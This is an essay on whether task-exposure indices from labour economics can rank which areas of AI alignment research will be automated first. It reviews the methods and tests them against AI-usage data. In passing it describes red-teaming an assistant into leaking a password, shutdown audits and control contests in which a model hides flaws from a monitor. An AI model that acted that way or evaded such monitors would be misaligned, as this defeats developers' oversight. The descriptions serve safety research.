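# Can task-exposure scores predict which parts of AI alignment research will be automated first?

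## Alignment research as a set of tasks, and why the order of automation matters

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may come to exceed human experts. It is part of AI safety research, which also includes measuring dangerous abilities in AI systems and designing safeguards for systems that nobody fully trusts. Some leading AI companies intend to hand a growing share of this work to AI. Labour economists score work tasks by how much AI could speed them up, which they call task exposure. If these scores could predict which parts of safety research AI will take over first, research planners would know where human effort is likely to stay scarce. Judging whether they can requires some idea of what safety researchers do.

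### The main areas of the field

Evaluations measure what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. A typical task is the automated audit, which Jan Leike (2026) describes in *Alignment is not solved* from his work at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown. The agent tries to get the model under study to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. Red teaming is the deliberate search for situations in which a system fails. For example, a red-teamer might build a fake company inbox and test whether an AI assistant with access to it can be tricked into leaking a password. The two areas overlap, since the audit is also a kind of red teaming.

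Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. For example, they might look for the internal signal that appears when a model recognises that it is being tested, suppress that signal, and see whether the model then behaves worse.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike defines scalable oversight as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. One technique is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question. A typical task is to run an experiment to see whether a non-expert judge picks the right answer more often after hearing them. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its developers and look for ways to use it safely anyway. They often build simulated contests in which one team instructs a model to slip a flaw into some code and the other designs a monitor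 to catch it.

Alignment theorists work on problems that experiments cannot yet settle, and they often use mathematics. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, studies ways to estimate how often a given model would cause a catastrophe. A theorist there might spend weeks looking for an estimator that works on a very small network.

These areas share much of their daily work. A researcher in any experimental area reads earlier papers, chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what it means. Whether AI will automate interpretability before scalable oversight therefore depends on which of these activities AI can take over and how much of each area's work they make up.

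### Why economists study tasks, and four things that are easy to confuse

Economists also analyse work by task, for a similar reason. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), Autor, Levy and Murnane sorted tasks into routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual, and argued that machines replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo later added the creation of new tasks, so that labour's share of income depends on whether new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones. A machine that prints boarding passes takes one task from an airline's check-in agent and leaves the agent more time for rebooking stranded passengers, a change that a single score for the whole job would not show.

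Leike pictures alignment research being automated in the same way. Filan asked him whether AI would replace team members one by one or types of task one by one, and Leike chose types of task. He expected people to focus increasingly on the tasks that remained.

Exposure is an estimate of what is technically possible. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, which counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. The measure does not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that displace them, and the paper does not predict when anyone will adopt the tools.

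Uplift is how much faster or more valuable a person's work becomes with AI. Leike reports an informal poll from late 2025 in which alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Their answers roughly measure how much they value the tools, and could be the same even if every researcher still did some of every task.

A task is fully automated when AI does it from start to finish and no person spends time on it. Whether AI then replaces workers depends on demand as well as technology. Alignment teams have had more promising projects than people to pursue them, as Leike has pointed out, so a team could automate half its tasks and still want to hire.

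Fully automating a task can raise output far more than halving the time it takes. Suppose AI fully automates tasks that fill a share *p* of a researcher's time, and the researcher spends the freed time on the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), which is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. This is why Leike told Filan that he wanted 99 or 99.9% of the tasks automated. If AI only halves the time those tasks take, the factor is 1/(1 − *p*/2), which never exceeds two. A research area in which every task counts as exposed could therefore see its output double or grow far more, and its exposure score would be the same in both cases. These calculations leave out time spent waiting for computers and assume that the mix of tasks stays fixed, but they show that automating the last few tasks affects the pace of a field far more than automating the first few.

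Eloundou and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether occupations break down entirely into tasks, and that a task list may leave out unstated skills that competent work requires. They write that the exposure analysis would largely fail if so. A task list for alignment research has also been hard to come by. Ought's *prize for alignment research tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 per contribution to a dataset of such tasks, partly to make progress on the disagreement over whether AI could help with alignment research at all.

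### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Safety research tasks also differ in how well people can judge the quality of the work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, develops Leike's earlier distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks.

A crisp task has clear success criteria that experts reliably agree on. The usual example is writing the code for an experiment. Another is lowering a model's rate of deception on a public benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents this kind of target in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

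A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Reading a red-teaming transcript is often fuzzy, because one reader may see a model deceiving its user where another sees a muddled answer. Some fuzzy work is still easy to check, because people recognise a good result even when they cannot say what makes it good.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task where people make systematic errors in judging the result. The main example in Bowkis and colleagues is the overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely a new AI system is to be safe. Ten papers may each provide evidence that a model is not secretly working against its developers. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, together they provide little more evidence than one, and a reviewer who shares the assumption will not notice the problem.

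The definition of exposure fits this last kind of task badly. Eloundou and colleagues count quality as equal when the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a language model had helped. That test is sensible for a business letter, but in a safety assessment the danger is an error that the recipient doesn't notice. A rater could therefore score the task as exposed because a model does it quickly and convincingly, even if the result is wrong.

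Bowkis and colleagues expect fuzzy tasks to be more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. A capabilities researcher can score a model on a benchmark and adjust its training, but an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model would do serious harm once deployed cannot deploy it to find out. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Someone training an AI to make money can start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and later let the AI try to raise the value of a company. Each step is riskier and more informative, and a failure along the way is survivable. Griffin doubts that alignment has a comparable series of steps.

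The contrast is weaker for some alignment work than for other work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work improves a number. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where further experiments can test how researchers interpret their results. And some is conceptual, which for Carlsmith means that people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing. He places a good deal of alignment research with experimental science and is fairly hopeful about automating it. He worries more about conceptual work, such as working out how a future system might go wrong. Work can also move between these categories. The first proposals for debate as an oversight method were conceptual, and researchers could run the experiments only once models were good enough. A task's score can therefore go out of date because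 the task has changed, even if the rater judged the AI correctly.

Researchers disagree about how much of the work is fuzzy. Leike says that decisions resting on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his field's time. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that judgement is mixed into other work. Automated red teaming looks crisp, yet whoever does it must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret and present the results. Both could be right, since a one-minute decision can determine whether a week of coding was useful. If so, a task list that gives "red-team the model" a single score would average over parts that AI may learn to do years apart.

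### Plans to automate the research

*A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022) is a standard statement of the idea of handing alignment research to AI. In start-ups, a minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's alignment MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems, so that people would not have to solve the whole problem themselves. He argued that evaluating an idea is often easier than having one, so researchers could pick the best of a hundred or a million machine-generated proposals. He also argued that automation would let organisations use computing power to make progress when they could not find enough skilled staff.

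Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP more strictly than Leike did in 2022, as one that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. The difference matters for forecasting because Carlsmith's version arrives only when the last task meets that standard, whereas Leike's requires only that enough tasks go faster. Even Carlsmith's version falls short of what he calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

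Most such plans assume an order. In the outline that Bowkis and colleagues give, AI agents begin with empirical work: writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations and red teaming. Each generation of agents helps researchers to judge whether the next is safe, and people delegate more as the agents improve. Carlsmith thinks that starting with empirical work would help with what comes later, because automated experimenters could run large numbers of tests on methods for checking conceptual research. If AI turned out to be good at producing persuasive theory before it was good at running the experiments that expose bad theory, the same plan would be in trouble. (Other objections to these plans depend on evidence that comes later.)

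It also matters whether safety or capabilities research is automated first. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the work of making AI more powerful. In the other, more powerful AI helps with alignment research, risk assessment and governance. He warns that the first loop could accelerate while the second is still limited by slow and scarce human researchers. Leike had conceded in 2022 that a system able to speed up alignment research might well speed up AI progress even more, because the everyday work is so similar.

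*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, uses two imagined worlds to show why the order matters. In World 1, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, so that a single year brings as much progress as the decade from 2015 to 2025. Alignment research gets a large speed-up only in 2032, because it needs new concepts and lacks clear feedback, and by then it lags far behind. In World 2, safety research speeds up first, and researchers solve central problems in theory and interpretability during 2030. Capabilities research in this world depends mostly on more computing power, so it gains little from the extra labour until 2032. The speed-ups come in 2030 and 2032 in both worlds and only their order differs, but World 2 looks much safer.

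Reality is likely to be messier than this illustration. Speed-ups in alignment and capabilities research may arrive together, and Leike suggested to Filan that an equal speed-up would favour alignment, because its community is smaller and has more to gain from added labour. Griffin notes that any comparison of speeds is imprecise, because progress in the two fields has no common unit. Researchers need to have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time systems reach that level.

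### What a successful forecast would have to get right

The two worlds concern safety research relative to capabilities research. The narrower question here is whether exposure scores can predict the order in which AI will automate the parts of safety research. A forecast could succeed weakly, by ranking the areas or tasks correctly, or strongly, by also predicting when each will be automated. The January 2026 forecast gives only an order. Exposure scores don't include dates either, so on their own they can provide at most a ranking.

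A ranking is enough for some decisions. A funder choosing whether to train more theorists or more evaluation engineers mainly needs to know whose work AI will take over later. A company deciding how long to hold back a more powerful model needs to know the timing, because a gap of two years between automated evaluations and automated theory calls for a different policy from a gap of two weeks. According to the January 2026 forecast, an advance in AI could speed up all areas almost at once, and then even a perfect ranking would be of little use.

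A fair test would also have to define automation in advance. The first area where AI halves the time most tasks take may not be the first where people can stop doing them. The same forecast uses a tenfold speed-up in progress, which better research could produce without fully automating anything. Nobody has yet published exposure scores for safety research and then carried out a planned check against later events.

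Such a test should also check whether exposure scores predict the order better than researchers' informed guesses, because the scores are useful only if they do. A correct ranking of the six areas would be less impressive than the 720 possible orders suggest, since researchers already have some idea of the answer. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* summarises the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's view that red teaming and evaluations are easier to automate than threat modelling and the more insight-heavy kinds of interpretability.

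## How task-exposure scores are built

Ranking the parts of safety research by exposure requires turning descriptions of work into numbers. Economists have done this for whole occupations since 2013, using five main methods. Nearly all of them start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks each involves. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies for the centre that maintains the database, and 16 of them used O\*NET. The methods differ mainly in who rates the work and what the final number means.

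### Jobs, activities, abilities and patents

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, rated whole jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read O\*NET job descriptions and labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about with a 1 or a 0. A job got a 1 only if they thought the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data. To score the other 632 jobs, they trained a statistical classifier on nine O\*NET variables describing skills that were then hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. The classifier gave a job a high probability of being automatable if its nine values resembled those of the jobs labelled 1.

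The result is an estimated probability that the whole job can be automated. Frey and Osborne don't specify a date for this, but put it at perhaps a decade or two away. They also suggest reading the scale as a rough timeline, with high-probability jobs automated first, so the idea that scores can predict order dates back to the start of the method.

Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the labelled jobs and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This was good evidence that the experts had labelled consistently, but not that their labels were right, because nobody had yet automated the jobs. Computer and information research scientists, the nearest occupation to an AI researcher, scored 0.015, the same as chief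 executives, presumably because the job demands originality, which lowers the score in this model. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne expect algorithms eventually to write programs to a given specification better than people do. A single score for the whole job can't show that some of its tasks may be easier to automate than others.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock's *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018) instead scored 2,069 detailed work activities, which are pieces of work that several occupations may share. Crowd workers judged each activity against 23 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One criterion is whether people can measure a task's actions and results well enough for a machine to learn how the actions lead to the results. The average answer is the activity's score for suitability for machine learning,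 which covers only technical feasibility and leaves out cost, law and custom.

Occupations score close together on this measure. Massage therapists came last with 2.78 and concierges joint first with 3.90, but the standard deviation across occupations was only 0.11 points, compared with 0.31 across tasks. Most jobs combine suitable tasks with unsuitable ones, and averaging their scores hides the difference. Task scores are therefore much more informative than job scores about what AI will do first.

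*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) bases its scores on human abilities. It takes ten applications of AI, such as language modelling and speech recognition, from a digital-rights group's record of progress on AI benchmarks. Crowd workers rated how closely each application relates to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as deductive reasoning. An ability's exposure score is the sum of its ratings, and an occupation's score depends on the abilities it requires. In slides for the OECD (2024), Seamans illustrated the method by comparing surgeons with slaughterhouse workers. Both need steady hands, but surgeons also need to reason and to notice when something is going wrong. AI applications relate to those abilities, and slaughterhouse workers, who need them less, are at the second percentile of exposure.

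The score measures an occupation's exposure relative to other occupations, and Felten and colleagues take no position on whether AI will assist or replace workers. They can rerun the calculation when the technology changes, as they did for chatbots in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023). But the scores would probably differ little between an interpretability researcher and an alignment theorist, since both rely on much the same reasoning abilities.

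The economist Michael Webb's 2019 method scores tasks without raters. As Putka and colleagues describe it, he took verb-noun pairs such as "diagnose disease" from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. A task scores higher the more often its pairs appear in the patents. With a different set of patents, the same procedure measures exposure to robots or to ordinary software. The score depends on what inventors choose to patent, so it would not change if a company automated all of its red teaming without patenting anything.

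Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared several of these measures occupation by occupation and found little agreement. Some disagreement is to be expected because the measures by Felten, Brynjolfsson and Webb rest on different assumptions about what AI can do, as Autor and his co-authors point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Of the methods Epoch AI reviewed, only surveys that ask experts to name a year give firm dates, and those surveys asked about whole occupations or the overall share of tasks.

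### The language-model rubric

Since 2023, the standard approach has been to rate directly how much a language model would help with each task. For *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, rate all 19,265 tasks in O\*NET. People used nearly the same rubric to rate the detailed work activities and some of the tasks.

The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI model of early 2023. This model handles only text, takes in up to 2,000 words, and knows nothing about the past year unless the worker supplies it. The rater applies the test of halved time at equal quality to this model and then picks a class:

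- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time without lowering the quality. Tasks that need a lot of face-to-face contact also go here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model can halve the time on its own, through a chat window. Writing code to instructions is an example.
- E2, exposure through extra software: the model alone may fall short, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would halve the time, for instance by searching an organisation's own files.
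- E3, exposure through image abilities: the worker would also need a system that can read or create images.

Eloundou and colleagues treat E3 as part of E2 in their analysis. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it because raters could interpret it easily. When they labelled tasks themselves, the threshold corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

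Each class then becomes a number. A task scores 1 if it is E1, δ if it is E2 or E3, and 0 if it is E0. The integration weight δ is the credit, from 0 to 1, that the index gives to speed-ups needing extra software or image abilities. An occupation's exposure is the sum of its task scores, with each score multiplied by the task's share of working time:

exposure = Σ (time share of task × score of task), where the time shares add up to 1.

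This notation comes from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), which rebuilt the index for current AI systems. It takes the time shares from estimates based on O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task. Eloundou and colleagues fixed δ at 0, 0.5 and 1, and named the resulting measures α, β and ζ. Their main weights ignored time and counted a job's core tasks twice as heavily as its supplemental ones. They admit that leaving out the relative importance of tasks gives some curious results, such as a fairly high exposure for barbers.

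Mouchel and colleagues stress that no data can determine the value of δ, which expresses how much credit someone wants to give today for software that nobody has built yet. The choice has large effects. In a later version of their study, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that simple chat interfaces affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, and that including current and likely future software raises that share to 46%.

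The ratings are less reliable than the formula. The annotators whom Eloundou and colleagues hired knew language models well from reviewing model outputs for OpenAI's alignment work, but they did not come from the range of occupations they were rating. They and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 for 81% of tasks, but each put only about 15% of tasks in that class, so two raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the annotators' ratings and GPT-4's was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted equally, so they agreed much more about whether AI could speed up a task at all than about whether it could do so without new software. Slightly rewording the prompt also lowered GPT-4's average score for an occupation from 0.33 to 0.26.

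Some of the rubric's own examples are debatable. It gives an E1 rating to a task that O\*NET lists for computer and information research scientists, to "apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology", on the grounds that the model learned the theory in training and the worker can type in the principles to adapt. Prescribing medication gets a lower exposure rating, E2, because a person still has to make the final decision. A rater who thought of innovation mainly as deciding what is worth building could easily have rated the research task E0. Signing off a safety assessment is a task where rules or norms call for human judgement, and Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to disagree about such tasks.

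Across the economy, occupations that depend on programming and writing had higher exposure at δ = 0.5, while those that depend on science and critical thinking had lower exposure. If the same pattern held within safety research, areas with a lot of engineering would rank above areas with a lot of conceptual work, as most researchers would guess. Occupations where mathematics is more important had lower exposure at δ = 0 but higher exposure at δ = 0.5, so it is unclear where alignment theory would rank.

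Two methods can score the same occupation very differently. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 4.7% probability of automation. Ten years later, GPT-4 rated all of their tasks E1, while human raters found the occupation fully exposed only if E2 tasks received full credit. Animal scientists had the second-lowest suitability for machine learning in 2018, but in 2023 the human raters placed them among the five most exposed occupations. AI had improved a great deal in between, but the raters were also answering different questions. A job can be impossible to automate as a whole and still consist mostly of reading and writing that a chatbot speeds up.

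Labels also go out of date. Mouchel and colleagues' rubric assumes a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software with the worker's permission. Summarising a 50-page report on an experiment was E2 under the old limit of 2,000 words and would probably be E1 now.

Their seven rating models also follow a stricter procedure, in which each model splits a task into two to five subtasks and labels the whole task according to the bottleneck that takes up most of the time. This prevents a small part that AI does well from determining the label. But it also means that in research, a quick decision about which experiment to run will rarely affect the label, however much depends on that decision.

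### An invented research week

The following example shows how the formula works for a safety researcher. The time shares and the classes are invented.

| Activity | Share of week | Class | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 40% | E1 | 0.4 |
| Reading and drafting | 20% | E1 | 0.2 |
| Interpreting results | 20% | E2 | 0.2 × δ |
| Choosing questions and judging safety evidence | 20% | E0 | 0 |

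Exposure is therefore 0.6 + 0.2δ, which is 0.6 if δ is 0, 0.7 if δ is 0.5, and 0.8 if δ is 1.

An exposure of 0.7 does not mean that AI will do 70% of the job. Suppose AI exactly halves the time for every task it speeds up. The work of a 40-hour week then takes 28 hours without extra software, and 24 hours with software that helps interpret results. Setting δ = 0.5 matches neither case, although one could read it as a 50% chance that somebody will build the software.

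The score also depends on how the activities are rated and weighted. A rater who followed the rubric's example about theoretical expertise and innovation could put the last row in E1 too, and exposure would then lie between 0.8 and 1. If the four activities counted equally, as four core tasks would in the original index, exposure at δ = 0.5 would fall from 0.7 to 0.625.

These choices can change the forecast order because they can raise one area's score more than another's. In another invented example, an evaluation engineer spends 60% of the week on E1 work and 40% on E0 work, so exposure is 0.6 whatever the value of δ. An interpretability researcher spends 30% on E1 work and 70% on E2 work, perhaps because most of the work takes place inside private models that a chatbot cannot reach. The interpretability researcher's exposure is 0.3 at δ = 0, 0.65 at δ = 0.5, and 1 at δ = 1, which puts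 it above the evaluation engineer's once δ exceeds about 0.43. Two forecasters who agree on what AI can do could therefore rank these researchers in opposite orders if they chose different values of δ.

### Why O\*NET cannot rank the areas of safety research

O\*NET has no occupation for safety researchers, so their scores can't simply be looked up. The nearest entry, O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, covers 40,300 US workers and lists 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

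This description seems to fit almost any research on AI. It covers red teaming, interpretability and control research, and, read loosely, alignment theory. It applies equally well to work on making models more powerful.

Other tasks on the list, such as preparing budgets, taking part in staffing decisions and maintaining network hardware, have little to do with research. The 15 tasks do not explicitly include running an experiment, reading the literature or writing a paper. An average score across the list would partly measure how well AI can manage a department.

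More careful rating would not solve the problem, because the scores belong to occupations and their listed tasks, and every area of safety research falls under the same occupation. Evaluations, interpretability and theory would all receive the same score, so the scores could not predict which would be automated first. Capabilities research also falls under that occupation, so the score could not predict whether safety work will speed up before or after capabilities work.

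The database covers the whole US economy, so it has little room for detail about a small, new field. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes the same criticism about AI research in general and offers a finer task list. Anyone who wants exposure scores for the areas of safety research also has to write the task list first. How finely they divide the work and how much time they assign to each part will affect the ranking before anyone rates the tasks.

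## How well exposure scores have predicted AI use and job changes

Anyone who scored the tasks in safety research for AI exposure would still need a reason to trust the scores. Researchers have tested exposure scores for other kinds of work by comparing them with each other, with records of what people use AI for, and with changes in pay and employment. The usage records are the most relevant to predicting which tasks will be automated first, although using AI for a task is still far from automating it.

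### Agreement between scores

The exposure indices from before ChatGPT mostly disagree with each other, so they can't all be right about which work AI will reach first. In Epoch AI's comparison, the closest pair was an early version of Felten and colleagues' ability-based index and the 2018 ratings of suitability for machine learning. Each explained only 8% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. The scores based on AI patents had no correlation with either. The indices' different assumptions may explain the disagreement, but a forecaster would still have had to choose between them.

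Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven exposure indices, including one they built from records of Claude and ChatGPT use. They found that, overall, the indices do not rank jobs similarly. The most exposed occupation was telephone operator in GPT-4's 2023 ratings, genetic counsellor in Felten and colleagues' index and wastewater treatment operator in the patent-based index. Indices from 2021 onwards agreed with each other somewhat more closely than older ones did.

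Some of the measures that agree share source data, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Steele and Cruz's index correlates at 0.89 with a usage measure that Massenkoff and McCrory published at Anthropic in 2026, but both draw on records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Felten and colleagues' index and the language-model rubric both start from O\*NET's job descriptions, so they are not wholly independent either, as Yu points out in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026).

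Exposure scores depend on which model does the rating, even when the rubric is the same. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models from three developers rate 44 general work activities, such as reading long documents, in each of 25 British occupation groups. Their rubric was a variant of the standard one that requires a time saving of 25% instead of 50%. The models' rankings were fairly similar, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. But the levels of their scores differed widely. Depending on the model, the share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%.

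This is fairly encouraging for forecasting the order of automation, which requires only ranks. But the models agreed most on the easy cases. All nine ranked storage, process plant and construction labourers among the bottom eight of 78 occupations. IT and telecommunications professionals came second on average, but their rank ranged from 1st to 12th. Ranking research areas would require agreement at this end of the list, among people who work at computers all day.

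Averaging scores from several models removes some of the noise. Henseke and colleagues found that running the same model twice gave nearly the same ranking, but switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking about as much as switching between developers. The average of all nine models had a reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for a single model. But a reliable average can still be inaccurate. If all nine models were trained on the same articles about which jobs AI will change, their scores would share the articles' mistakes, and averaging would not reveal them. This risk is probably greater for safety research, since most writing about automating it comes from a small community.

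### Predicting which tasks people use AI for

The earliest indices predicted real automation poorly. O\*NET surveys workers about how automated their jobs are. Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the 2018 suitability ratings were both associated with increases on that measure, but according to Epoch AI's review, the association disappeared once researchers controlled for ordinary job features, such as whether a machine sets the pace.

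Ratings by language models have done better. Henseke and colleagues checked theirs against a survey that asked British workers whether they used AI software. The ratings had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.72, which is the probability that a randomly chosen worker who uses AI has a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen worker who doesn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

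AI use also spread roughly in order of rated exposure. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, estimated use rose from 31% to 47% among the most exposed fifth of workers and stayed below 10% among the least exposed fifth. This comes close to a successful prediction of order, but all nine models came out in 2024 or later, so they may have learned from their training data who was already using AI. About a third of the link between exposure and AI use also disappeared when Henseke and colleagues controlled for workers' use of other technology, so the scores were partly identifying people with computer-based jobs.

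The most detailed test concerns tasks instead of workers. Massenkoff and McCrory matched Claude conversations and automated requests to O\*NET tasks, and counted a task as used if it had at least 100 observations, about 0.0025% of the traffic. Mouchel and colleagues then examined how well exposure scores separate used tasks from unused ones. They compared GPT-4's 2023 ratings, which most later work relies on, with new ratings from seven open-weight models, each of which rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET.

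Mouchel and colleagues ran the seven models with and without extra context. With context, each model read up to five news or research passages about the task and some survey data about the occupation, then followed the stricter procedure of looking for the part of the task that takes up most of the time. The researchers also combined the ratings, both as a plain average and with weights they fitted to Claude usage on 80% of the tasks. They tested on the remaining tasks that had a full set of scores, 3,391 in all, of which 257 had recorded use.

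| Source of the scores | AUC, all 3,391 tasks | AUC, the 1,863 tasks that GPT-4 rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 0.766 | 0.543 |
| Seven models, no context | 0.813 | 0.653 |
| Seven models, no context, weights fitted to usage | 0.821 | 0.670 |
| Seven models, with context | 0.797 | 0.642 |
| Seven models, with context, weights fitted to usage | 0.791 | 0.642 |

The 2023 benchmark appears to predict fairly well across all tasks, but it does little better than chance among the tasks it marks as feasible (any class other than E0).

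Most of the 0.766 AUC follows from how Massenkoff and McCrory defined usage. They counted a task as used only if GPT-4 had rated it feasible in 2023. A task rated infeasible (E0) has a recorded usage of zero however often people took it to Claude, so a used task always has a higher benchmark score than an infeasible one. Of the 3,134 unused tasks in the test, 1,528 (48.8%) were infeasible. A benchmark that ordered the feasible tasks at random would therefore still reach an AUC of 0.488 + 0.512 × 0.5 = 0.744. GPT-4's ordering of the feasible tasks added only 0.022.

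The filter may have removed very little real use. If people hardly ever ask a chatbot to do E0 tasks, most of those zeros are genuine and the benchmark predicted them correctly. The data can't show whether this is the case, because recorded usage would be zero either way. Henseke and colleagues offer some independent support. They matched 630 clusters of Claude conversations to their 44 activities without such a filter, and found that activities with higher exposure had clearly more traffic, even within the same occupation group. But their activities range from writing long documents to using physical strength, so many of these distinctions are also easy to make.

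The benchmark divides feasible tasks only into those with direct exposure (E1) and those whose exposure depends on extra software or image abilities (E2 or E3). This distinction is a weak predictor of use. Mouchel and colleagues' counts imply that people used Claude for about 19% of the E1 tasks and 15% of the E2 tasks. The distinction may never have been very informative, or the labels may have gone out of date since 2023.

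The seven newer models do better, but with AUCs of 0.642 to 0.670, they still pick the used task in only about two out of three pairs. Part of their advantage is that their scores are finer, since an average of seven ratings can take many values and GPT-4's rating can take only three. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded the new scores to the same three values, they were no better than the benchmark across all tasks, and reached 0.598 to 0.639 among feasible ones. The extra context did not improve the ranking either. For whole occupations, the old and new scores had almost the same rank correlation with usage, about 0.7.

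Massenkoff and McCrory's records come from August and November 2025, according to Steele and Cruz. The seven models rated the tasks later and were given a description of 2026 systems, so their results show how well a score can describe recent use. Only GPT-4's ratings were made before the recorded use, and they did barely better than chance among feasible tasks.

Usage records are also incomplete. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use, and a task may be missing because people do it with another company's product. The scores can also miss use that did happen. The plain average with context put 12% of the used tasks in E0, and the version with fitted weights put 24% there. Many of these tasks involve some writing, such as a critical care nurse documenting a patient's history, but most of the time goes to other work. A rubric based on whether AI halves the total time will miss this use.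 The same could happen in red teaming if AI took over writing the report while people still spent most of their time looking for failures.

Records from other companies provide a partial check. Tomlinson and co-authors matched conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to work activities and also sorted O\*NET tasks into physical and non-physical ones. Mouchel and colleagues used that sorting to test exposure ratings without Anthropic data. GPT-4's ratings separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.815, and the newer ratings did so with AUCs of 0.866 to 0.915. Exposure scores evidently distinguish physical from non-physical work well, which probably accounts for much of their success across the economy.

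Measured AI use also depends on the product. Steele and Cruz found that people at work used ChatGPT especially often for making decisions and for finding and interpreting information, whereas consulting, advising and teaching ranked high for Claude. A score may therefore predict use less well for one company's users than for another's, and safety researchers inside AI companies may rely on internal tools that don't appear in public records.

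The integration weight δ, the credit given to E2 and E3 tasks, makes an even larger difference to the totals. This table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 0.5:

| δ | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models, with context | Seven models, with context, weights fitted to usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
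| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the same judgments about what AI can do, the benchmark's count rises from 5.5 million at δ = 0, the lowest of the three counts, to 74.1 million at δ = 1, the highest. The ranking of occupations also depends on δ. The benchmark and the index with fitted weights have a rank correlation of 0.92 across occupations at δ = 0.5, but only 0.54 at δ = 0.

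Henseke and colleagues estimated the weight that best matches workers' reported AI use. In most of their models it was around a third, with wide uncertainty, and using it instead of 0.5 hardly changed the predictions. The estimate reflects use in 2023 and 2024 and would presumably rise as companies build the missing software, so forecasters can't treat it as fixed for later years.

### Pay and employment

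Job changes are harder to predict than AI use. Manning, a co-author of *GPTs are GPTs*, explains in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* that exposure scores leave out obstacles to adoption, changes in demand, dependencies between tasks, future AI progress and entirely new tasks. Manning concludes that nobody yet knows how accurate scores based on task descriptions are.

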